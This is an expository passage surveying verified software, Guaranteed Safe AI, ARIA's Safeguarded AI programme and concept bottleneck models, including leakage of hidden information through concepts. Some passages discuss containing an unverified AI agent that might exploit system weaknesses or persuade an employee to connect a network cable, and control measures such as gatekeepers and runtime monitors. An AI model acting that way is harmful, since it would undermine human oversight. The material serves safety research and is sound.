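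Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing network with a program extracted from it. Let N(x) be the dose that the network recommends for record x, and P(x) the dose that the program recommends. A proof that P(x) = N(x) for every record would not make anybody safer, because if N recommends an unsafe 500 milligrams for some unusual patient, so does P. The benefit comes from a second proof, that P(x) stays within the hospital's weight-based limit for every record. If P exceeds the limit for some record, engineers have to change it, and it then no longer matches N. So P should match N only where N is right, and the specification has to define where that is. Such a specification is easy to write for a maximum dose, but nobody knows how to write one for a network that translates novels.

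Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues extracted programs from very small neural networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their method converts a network's internal numbers into whole numbers, treats the result as a machine with a limited set of states, and searches for short formulas that describe how the states change. It produced a correct Python program for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, and it failed 13 of the tasks that the extraction method solved.

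A different approach keeps the network and proves something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on how accurately small transformers pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. Checking every possible input always gives a proof, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. Shorter proofs seemed to require an understanding of how the network worked, and they were hard to obtain because many small, patternless errors in the weights added up. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the no-crash proofs for conventional software at Anthropic and Theorem.

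This finding bears on the main disagreement about the proposal. A sceptic can object that a language model may not contain a short program, and that a faithful translation of its billions of weights would be as unreadable as the weights themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that nobody needs to read the program as long as a kernel can check the proof. But a person or machine still has to find that proof, and if short proofs depend on understanding the network, its unreadability is still an obstacle. The experiments on tiny networks don't show whether better AI systems could overcome it.

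In 2023 they considered writing the code and writing the proof the two really hard steps, and predicted that AI would soon take over both. That has so far come true for conventional software, which they had also proposed as an early target. Tegmark's foundation is working on such software too. His 2026 slides present its Lean verification of a conventional cryptographic library and chart the verification status of the project's functions. The foundation is also a partner in Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.

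### Verified software and the AI that wrote it

Gemini wrote the proofs about Signal's library, libsignal, but the theorems are no evidence about how Gemini behaves elsewhere. They would still hold if Gemini wrote insecure code for its next user or deceived someone in a conversation. Because the kernel checks the proofs, the model's character is irrelevant to whether this program has the properties in its specification, but it could still matter for other properties and other programs.

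A machine-checked proof about a program is enough when the model's work ends before the program goes into use. If an AI system writes a dosing program and the hospital runs only that program, the proof covers the software that sets the dose. A refund agent differs because a language model keeps choosing what to do and say while it serves customers, and a proof about the payment software would not apply to what the model tells them.

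Verified software can help contain an unverified AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the computers they run on. A patch removes one such weakness, while a proof can remove a whole class of them, although according to the agenda verification cannot eliminate every risk. A proof that an agent's programs cannot reach the network would hold however skilled the agent became, provided that the computer behaved as modeled in the proof. It would not stop the agent from persuading an employee to connect a network cable, because the proof covers the computer but not the people around it.

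## Safety guarantees that depend on a model of the world

A proof can cover events outside the computer only if somebody describes those events mathematically. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and 12 others, 2024) builds a framework around such descriptions. It compares AI with early civil engineering. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

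### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a hospital connects a neural network to a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein. Every minute, the network reads the amount of drug in the blood and chooses how much to add. The hospital could limit each dose, but small doses can still build up. It wants the amount in the patient's blood never to exceed 10 units, because breathing may fail above that level.

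The framework needs three components to guarantee this:

- The world model predicts what each action will lead to. Here it assumes that the body removes 10% of the drug each minute, so an amount c becomes 0.9c + u after a dose of u.
- The safety specification defines acceptable outcomes in the terms of the world model. Here it requires c ≤ 10 at every minute.
- The verifier takes the controller (the network that chooses the doses), the world model and the specification, and works out how likely the controller is to break the specification.

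The result is a bound on a probability:

P_M(violation within n steps) ≤ ε.

The subscript M means that the probability is calculated within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. If the verifier cannot establish the bound, the controller's output never reaches the pump. The guarantee does not depend on how engineers produced the network, so the network can remain unreadable.

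The framework grades each way of building a component by how much safety it would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it would be to build.

| | World model (levels 0–5) | Specification (levels 0–7) | Verifier (levels 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 1–5: various kinds of testing |
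| Middle | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few properties | 8: a search with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| High | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| Highest | 5: none, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

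A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of a sensor and a much looser model of the people around it. The pump would have a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier if experts had audited its model.

### How a small modelling error swamps the bound

The hospital cares about the risk to the patient, which may differ from the risk in the model. One way to measure the gap is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that for every state and dose, the model's prediction for the next minute is within a distance δ of the truth. The model and reality can then be pictured running side by side, with at most a probability δ of separating at each step. The chance that they have separated after n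 steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is never more than nδ. Therefore

P_real(violation within n steps) ≤ ε + nδ.

If the certified risk ε is one in a million, δ is 0.001 and n is 100 minutes, then nδ is 0.1, or 0.095 by the exact formula. The true risk could therefore be nearly one in ten, about 95,000 times the certified figure. A better proof would not help, because the 0.1 remains even if ε falls to zero. Reducing the model's contribution to one in a million would require a δ of at most one in 100 million.

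Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most 0.001 per step, a controller that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality over 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

These are worst cases. Many errors are harmless, and a model that overestimates the amount of drug in the blood errs on the safe side. But somebody still has to find out how large and dangerous the errors are. Suppose the model's only error is leaving out a valve that occasionally sticks open. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the valve sticks less than once in 100 million minutes would take 300 million minutes of testing without a stuck valve. That would take 570 years with one pump, or about seven months with 1,000 pumps. Testing therefore remains necessary unless engineers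 can rule out the fault in some other way, and it is much harder when only one copy of the system exists.

The error also has to be small wherever the controller may go, including places for which there is little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward, and its world model predicts no collision because it has no data on the forklifts there. A controller that searches for the best plan may favor plans that look good because of such errors. Li and colleagues add that researchers rarely measure whether robot programs that succeed in a simulator also succeed in reality.

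### Certificates for learned controllers

Even within the model, a verifier cannot try every possible sequence of doses. Engineers can avoid this with a certificate, a mathematical function that proves a property of the whole system if it meets a few conditions. A barrier function B proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
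- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is still zero or negative after the next step.

For the pump, B(c) = c − 8 works if the network never adds more than 0.8 units while the blood contains 8 units or less. The patient starts with no drug, so B starts at −8. Any amount above 10 makes B positive. If the blood contains 8 units or less, the next amount is at most 0.9 × 8 + 0.8 = 8, so the amount can never pass 8.

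A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For systems with random behaviour, related certificates bound the probability of failure using a quantity that falls on average.

In more complicated systems nobody can guess a suitable function, so engineers train one neural network as the controller and another as the certificate. A separate program must check the conditions at every point in the relevant region, because a network can satisfy them on all its training examples and fail between them. Engineers add any counterexample the program finds to the training data. As with other machine-checked proofs, they have to trust the checker but not the networks that do the difficult search.

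Checking becomes hard as systems grow. A simple checker might divide the range of each variable into 100 intervals. A swinging pendulum has two variables, its angle and speed, which gives 10,000 combinations. Six variables give a trillion, and twenty give 10⁴⁰. Better methods avoid examining most of these combinations, but Delgrange still sees severe limits in neural certificates and probabilistic shields. He says they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

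A certificate also depends on the model. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys removes only 5% of the drug each minute, and the network adds 0.8 units every minute. The amount passes 10 after 20 minutes and climbs towards 16. The check was still correct, because every condition holds for a patient who removes 10%.

### Predictions from several explicit hypotheses

Instead of relying on one model, a system could keep several and weigh them by the evidence. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. The system makes predictions but has no goals of its own to pursue. If D is the data and T a theory, the probability that an action causes harm is

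P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | action, T),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the data give a probability of 0.95 to the theory that a patient removes 10% of the drug and 0.05 to the theory that she removes 5%. Adding 0.8 units a minute for 100 minutes is safe under the first theory and certain to break the limit under the second. The combined risk is 5%, whereas the more likely theory alone would give zero.

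Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for another AI system. It would block an action that had more than a set probability of violating any plausible interpretation of the safety specification. If "harm" might mean either failed breathing or low blood oxygen, a dose would have to be acceptable under both readings. The proposal includes this rule because a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Bengio, who co-wrote both papers, and his colleagues see this as a problem for Guaranteed Safe AI too.

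The method protects against uncertainty only among the theories it considers. If none of them includes a sticking valve, the combined risk will leave it out too. Considering all possible theories exactly would take far too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample theories in approximately the right proportions. They expect the sample to approach the correct distribution with more training, but this does not by itself show how far off it is at any given moment.

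Some parts of such a system exist. Delgrange cites learned world models with errors that researchers can estimate, though the estimates are conservative and often assume that the agent has explored everything. He also proposes that a language model write candidate world models as short programs. A verifier would check these programs, and the agent would test them against new observations. In 2026 he still presented this combination as a research agenda, with unsolved problems such as inconsistent programs.

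### Whether anyone can model biology, people and society

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that the most serious dangers involve things nobody can model well enough. Andrew Dickson raised this objection in a 2024 essay, which Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, quotes and answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson points out that engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander but had no proof that the landing would succeed. He does not expect guarantees that DNA-synthesis machines are safe, that drones will never harm people or that chatbots will never misinform, and he thinks a guarantee against losing control of AI is even less likely.

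Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only replaces one problem with another, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

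Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. The framework's formal definition allows a world model to return a set of possible distributions for the next state, and the verifier must then check the worst of them. If the true distribution always lies within the set, the term nδ disappears from the bound. The pump's model could allow for patients who remove from 5% to 15% of the drug each minute. To keep the amount at 8 or below, the dose u must satisfy 0.95 × 8 + u ≤ 8, so u can be at most 0.4.

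This protects the patient with failing kidneys but halves the maximum dose for everyone. In a typical patient the drug would level off at 4 units instead of 8, which may not relieve the pain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by specifying what people might do without predicting what they will do. But if the model allows for a nurse emptying the syringe at any moment, no controller can pass.

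Ammann also applies the idea to biology. She argues that we could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair could help the virus enter. This would not require simulating a human body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities. The test would need a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair. It also covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison would need a separate rule.

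In a comment on her essay, Omohundro proposes a simpler solution. A safety board would approve a list of harmless sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. This is much more practical, but it replaces the model of the biology with the board's judgement, which becomes part of the trusted base.

Ammann also limits the framework to fields with a solid scientific basis and no dominant chaotic effects, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. She thereby concedes a good part of Dickson's objection. Hatfield-Dodds complains in a comment that advocates choose well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but argue for the approach's importance by appealing to the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI.

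His complaint is fair when the danger is an AI system that manipulates people. It applies less to Ammann's proposal to protect power grids, water supplies and software, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage from a hostile AI even if nobody could model that AI.

Another response is to watch for signs that the model is wrong. If the pump's model predicts at most 8 units and the sensor reads 8.4, a monitor can stop the pump, and the amount will start to fall before it reaches 10. Ammann describes a more general version, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a conservative backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over the next couple of steps. If it can't, the backup takes over.

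Runtime monitoring is useful even when there is a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The more serious limitation is that monitoring works only when the error becomes visible while recovery is still possible. For example, a hospital can stop a pump when the monitor detects an error, but no one can recall a virus after its release.

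Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approving a controller for a short period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier but doesn't by itself remove the modelling error. Twenty approvals of five minutes each still cover 100 minutes, so an error of 0.001 per minute adds up to 0.1. The total falls only if new measurements correct the model or trigger the backup in time.

Their most general defence is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. However, such a system would not show that people could read and check those models. They acknowledge elsewhere that modelling human behaviour may require giving up either accuracy or readability.

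### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, had already set out to produce one through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's public launch on 11 April 2024.

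*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. A backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over whenever verification failed. The work had three parts: mathematical tools, specialised AI systems to use them, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full use could be worth billions of pounds.

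Dalrymple also wanted governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. He argued that they might do so if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second part shortly before applications closed for its main funding round. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities a dedicated team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and he thought ARIA would probably have selected no team.

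ARIA later also cancelled the next funding round for physical applications but let the existing first-phase projects finish. One of these had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme page, explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally dangerous model without one.

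Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director. Under her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million once meant for specialised AI goes to tools that let large groups of AI agents produce verified software, models and proofs. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control rely on.

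ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. It did not report that its researchers had tried and failed to model a physical system, so the change is not evidence that Dickson was right. But it cancelled the round meant to put guarantees into physical systems, and turned first to a field where the world model mostly describes computers and attackers' abilities. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

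## Layers of human-readable concepts inside a network

A concept bottleneck is a layer that shows which human-readable features, called concepts, a network detected. A radiologist can judge the network's diagnosis of a knee X-ray by looking for those concepts, such as bone spurs, herself. She does not need a verifier or a mathematical model of the patient's knee, but she gets no formal guarantee about the output. In Guaranteed Safe AI, a verifier checks the controller's behaviour against a world model, so the controller can remain unreadable.

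### From X-ray to concepts to grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, converted ordinary image networks by resizing one layer so that it held one number per concept. Their main example grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3. The first part of the network, g, takes an X-ray x and estimates ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, receives only those ten numbers and computes the grade:

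ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Training requires X-rays that radiologists have labelled with both the concepts c and the grade y. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

The first term measures the error in the grade, and the second adds up the errors in the concepts. The weight λ determines how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, training becomes ordinary end-to-end learning, and the ten numbers need not correspond to the concepts.

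Sequential training first trains g to predict the concepts, then trains f on g's estimates. Independent training trains f on the radiologists' concept labels, so f receives g's estimates only once the model is in use.

Koh and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake, in units of grades. All the figures are from 2020 and reflect the image networks of that time.

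| Training | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary end-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading the knees, where doctors define the grade by much the same concepts. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, all three versions were less accurate than the ordinary network. They were more accurate than it when the researchers gave each species a typical background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. In that test, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%, probably because many species share a concept like wing colour, so the concept is less closely tied to any one background.

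A person can also correct a concept while the model is in use. If the radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that number and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimates with the labels in their data. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, because its f was trained on true values.

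Correcting a model's concept estimates does not always help. When the researchers trained a joint model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its estimates with the true concept values slightly increased the error. The model's estimates had diverged from the concepts they were named after.

### How a concept can carry hidden information

This drift is an example of leakage, in which a concept's number carries information that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a network estimates the probability of a bone spur and uses only that number to classify knee arthritis as mild or severe. Of 100 knees whose X-rays all show a spur, 50 have severe arthritis and 50 have mild arthritis. The presence of a spur does not help tell them apart, so a model without leakage would be right half the time.

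But the network could output 0.9 for the severe cases and 0.6 for the mild ones. Both numbers are above 0.5, so a doctor reads "spur present" every time, and the concept is correct on all 100 X-rays. If f calls everything above 0.75 severe, the diagnosis is also correct on all 100, because the number labelled "bone spur" also encodes severity, which is hidden from a doctor who reads only "spur present".

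Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal condition for this kind of leakage:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Among these 100 X-rays, the true concept C provides 0 bits of information about the severity Y, while the network's estimate Ĉ provides 1 bit.

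The joint loss can reward this behaviour. A common loss for probabilities is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that doesn't leak predicts a spur with near certainty, so its concept loss is close to 0, but it can only give each diagnosis a probability of one half, so its diagnosis loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The leaking network has an average concept loss of 0.31 and a diagnosis loss close to 0. Leaking therefore gives a lower joint loss whenever 0.31λ is less than 0.69, which means any λ below about 2.2. A larger λ would not solve the problem, because the network could use probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 instead, which would give a lower joint loss for any λ up to about 46.

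If a doctor correctly confirms the spur by setting its value to 1, f classifies every knee as severe, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, which makes 0.6 and 0.9 identical. Independent training also helps, because f learns from true labels and so cannot learn the code. Both remedies remove information the model was using, so accuracy usually falls.

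### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how these models are defined. Training requires each number to encode its concept, but nothing prevents it from encoding other information too. In the extreme case, a single number could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement.

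Their clearest demonstration uses computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The task was to identify an object's shape, but the named concepts covered other properties, such as colour and size, which are almost useless for predicting shape. A standard concept bottleneck model still identified the shape correctly every time.

To make the bottleneck stricter, the researchers added a third term to the loss that pulls the internal number towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the knee example, every X-ray with a spur would get nearly the same number, so the number could not carry a code. The table shows the share of correct answers with the strictest version.

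| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal classes | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a defect, because it shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the named concepts. Accuracy fell only slightly on the real photographs, where the concepts were relevant to the task. The shapes are an extreme case, chosen so that a model using only the named concepts would have to fail.

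These results also affect how to read the 2020 comparison, because a concept model that matches an ordinary network may have good concepts or may have leaked information through them. How much accuracy a concept model loses also depends on the comparison. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.9% accuracy on the birds for a network without concepts and 64% to 71% for four plain concept bottlenecks, a far larger gap than in either earlier study. The gap was 2 to 6 percentage points on animals and about 7 on a third collection of photographs.

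Galliamov and colleagues also penalised excess information in the concept layer, and accuracy often rose. On the third collection, one model improved from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% achieved by the network without concepts. Almudévar and colleagues' mildest penalty also raised bird accuracy slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%, so these gains may not conflict with the losses in the table. A light penalty may discourage the network from memorising irrelevant details, while a strict one also removes details it needs.

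Another way to prevent a private code is to pass only ordinary text from one network to the next. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues use an existing image model to write several captions for each picture, and software deletes any class names. A second network classifies the picture from the captions alone. The image model is not trained on the task, so training cannot create a private code between the two networks. People can read all the text the second network receives, but that network is still opaque.

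### Side channels and how to measure them

Ten concepts rarely capture everything relevant in an image. Rather than let the missing information leak through the concepts, designers can add a side channel of unnamed numbers z, computed directly from the image, so that the prediction becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, z). The model can then match the accuracy of an ordinary network whatever the concepts are. But people cannot interpret z, and Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that it makes corrections less clean. If the radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concepts, z may still carry evidence of it.

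Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They run the model once normally and once with the side channel's content replaced by values that do not depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the prediction stays the same. If the grade changes on 400 of 1,000 X-rays, the score is 60%.

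Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts contained everything necessary. When the researchers penalised differences between the two runs, the scores rose, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. One model judged from photographs whether a face was young. It was 84.9% accurate without the penalty and 84.8% with it, but the penalty shifted its largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

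A simple, readable f can make a model more dependent on the side channel z. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, so if f is restricted to weighted sums, the model has to rely on z. If f were a neural network, it could compute the answer from the concepts alone, but it would be hard to read.

The score also doesn't measure leakage inside the concepts. The model that encoded severity as 0.6 or 0.9 would score 100% because it has no side channel.

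### The case for some leakage, and the trouble with partial corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. If the concepts for an animal classifier do not include scales, a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. A user also cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, because the concepts do not determine the answer. He accepts that leakage can help a model exploit misleading patterns in its data, but points out that all neural networks have this problem.

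He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. This is supposed to hold if the model's internal numbers retain the information needed for the task and the information about each concept sits in the part that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss term for the error that remains after someone has corrected all the concepts.

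In practice, a busy radiologist might correct only one or two concepts. Suppose f adds a spur score and a narrowing score. The true scores are 1 and 2, so the grade should be 3. The network estimates 2 and 1, so the errors cancel and the grade is still 3. If the radiologist corrects only the spur score, the grade falls to 2. It returns to 3 only when she corrects the narrowing score too. A side channel can cause a similar problem if it has learned to compensate for a common concept error, because it keeps compensating after the error is corrected.

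In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that his two conditions do not prevent concept corrections from doing harm. For any amount of harm, they can construct a case in which one condition holds exactly, the other holds as nearly as desired, and correcting the concepts does more harm than that amount.

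They then trained side-channel models on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

The harm was usually small. At the worst point in each order, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after all 50 corrections in models without the extra term. These figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction could do more harm on an individual photograph.

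Verghese and colleagues reduced the problem by adding another loss term that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst rise fell to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. A radiologist using such a model would face less risk from a partial correction, but she still could not assume that every accurate correction improves the grade.

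### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A language model writes about almost every subject, so it probably needs more than the ten concepts that may be enough for a knee. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to make such models readable by design, and warns that tying internal numbers to human concepts may limit what a model can express. Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, is the largest test of this concern among the studies here. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

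No suitable list of concepts existed, so the team extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. These range from broad themes such as sport to narrow topics and features of style such as sarcasm. Another model then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. The team trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion with extra code and mathematics.

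The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token. It splits the score of a token y into a sum:

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 5, with 3 from football, 1 from news reporting and 1 from the residual. Removing the football concept lowers the score by exactly 3. A user can therefore steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept, without retraining it.

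The residual is this model's side channel. In the invented example, it supplies a fifth of the score. The real share varies between predictions, so the design reports the residual with each one. In experiments with models of different sizes, Madsen and colleagues found that the share passing through the concepts grew with the amount of computing power used for training. Models trained with more computing power also predicted concepts more accurately and separated named from unnamed content more cleanly.

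On standard tests, Steerling came within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That extra computing power probably explains some of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. In a better test, the researchers trained models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling's weights and would make up less than 1% in a model as large as the leading ones, but nobody has yet shown that the reduction stays small at that size.

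The exact sum means that the model reports each concept's contribution correctly, but a concept's label may still mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. They also don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The concepts show what went into the choice of a token, but the large network that calculates their strengths is as hard to read as any other.

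### Whether concepts help people decide

Most of this research measures the models alone, although readable concepts are meant to help the people who use them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited 705 people online to test whether they do. In one experiment, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

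The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four groups. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and the fourth could change those concepts and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them.

| Help from the model | Emails correct | Sparrows correct |
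|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. So most of the improvement may have come from the answer.

The concepts did help on some of the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. People mostly used the editing feature as intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones.

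About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the editing group's accuracy on the sparrow task rose to 86%, compared with 79% in the answer-only group, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that editing helps, because people who bother to edit may be more careful to begin with, and the researchers could not exclude careless people from the answer-only group in the same way. They reply that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email task. That counts against carelessness as the whole explanation, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

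Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and people actually use them. A radiologist's work might meet these conditions, but the study's participants were not experts and chose between only two categories. The researchers also limited the display to six concepts to avoid overloading people. A model like Steerling would have to select a few of its 33,000 concepts for each reader, and could leave out an important one.

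## Breaking tasks into steps that people can review

A concept layer shows which features a network used for one prediction, but many jobs people want to give AI systems are longer, such as finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular patient. Designers can divide such a job into steps, each with a written result that a person can judge. Process supervision trains the system on those judgements, while outcome supervision trains it only on judgements of the final answer.

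### Ought's case for judging steps

Ought uses the iron question as an example. The system first clarifies what kind of iron and what benefit the person has in mind, then searches for studies. For each study, it checks whether the participants resemble the patient, whether the study was a randomised trial, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards studies that fail these checks and summarises the rest. If none remain, it relaxes the question and searches again.

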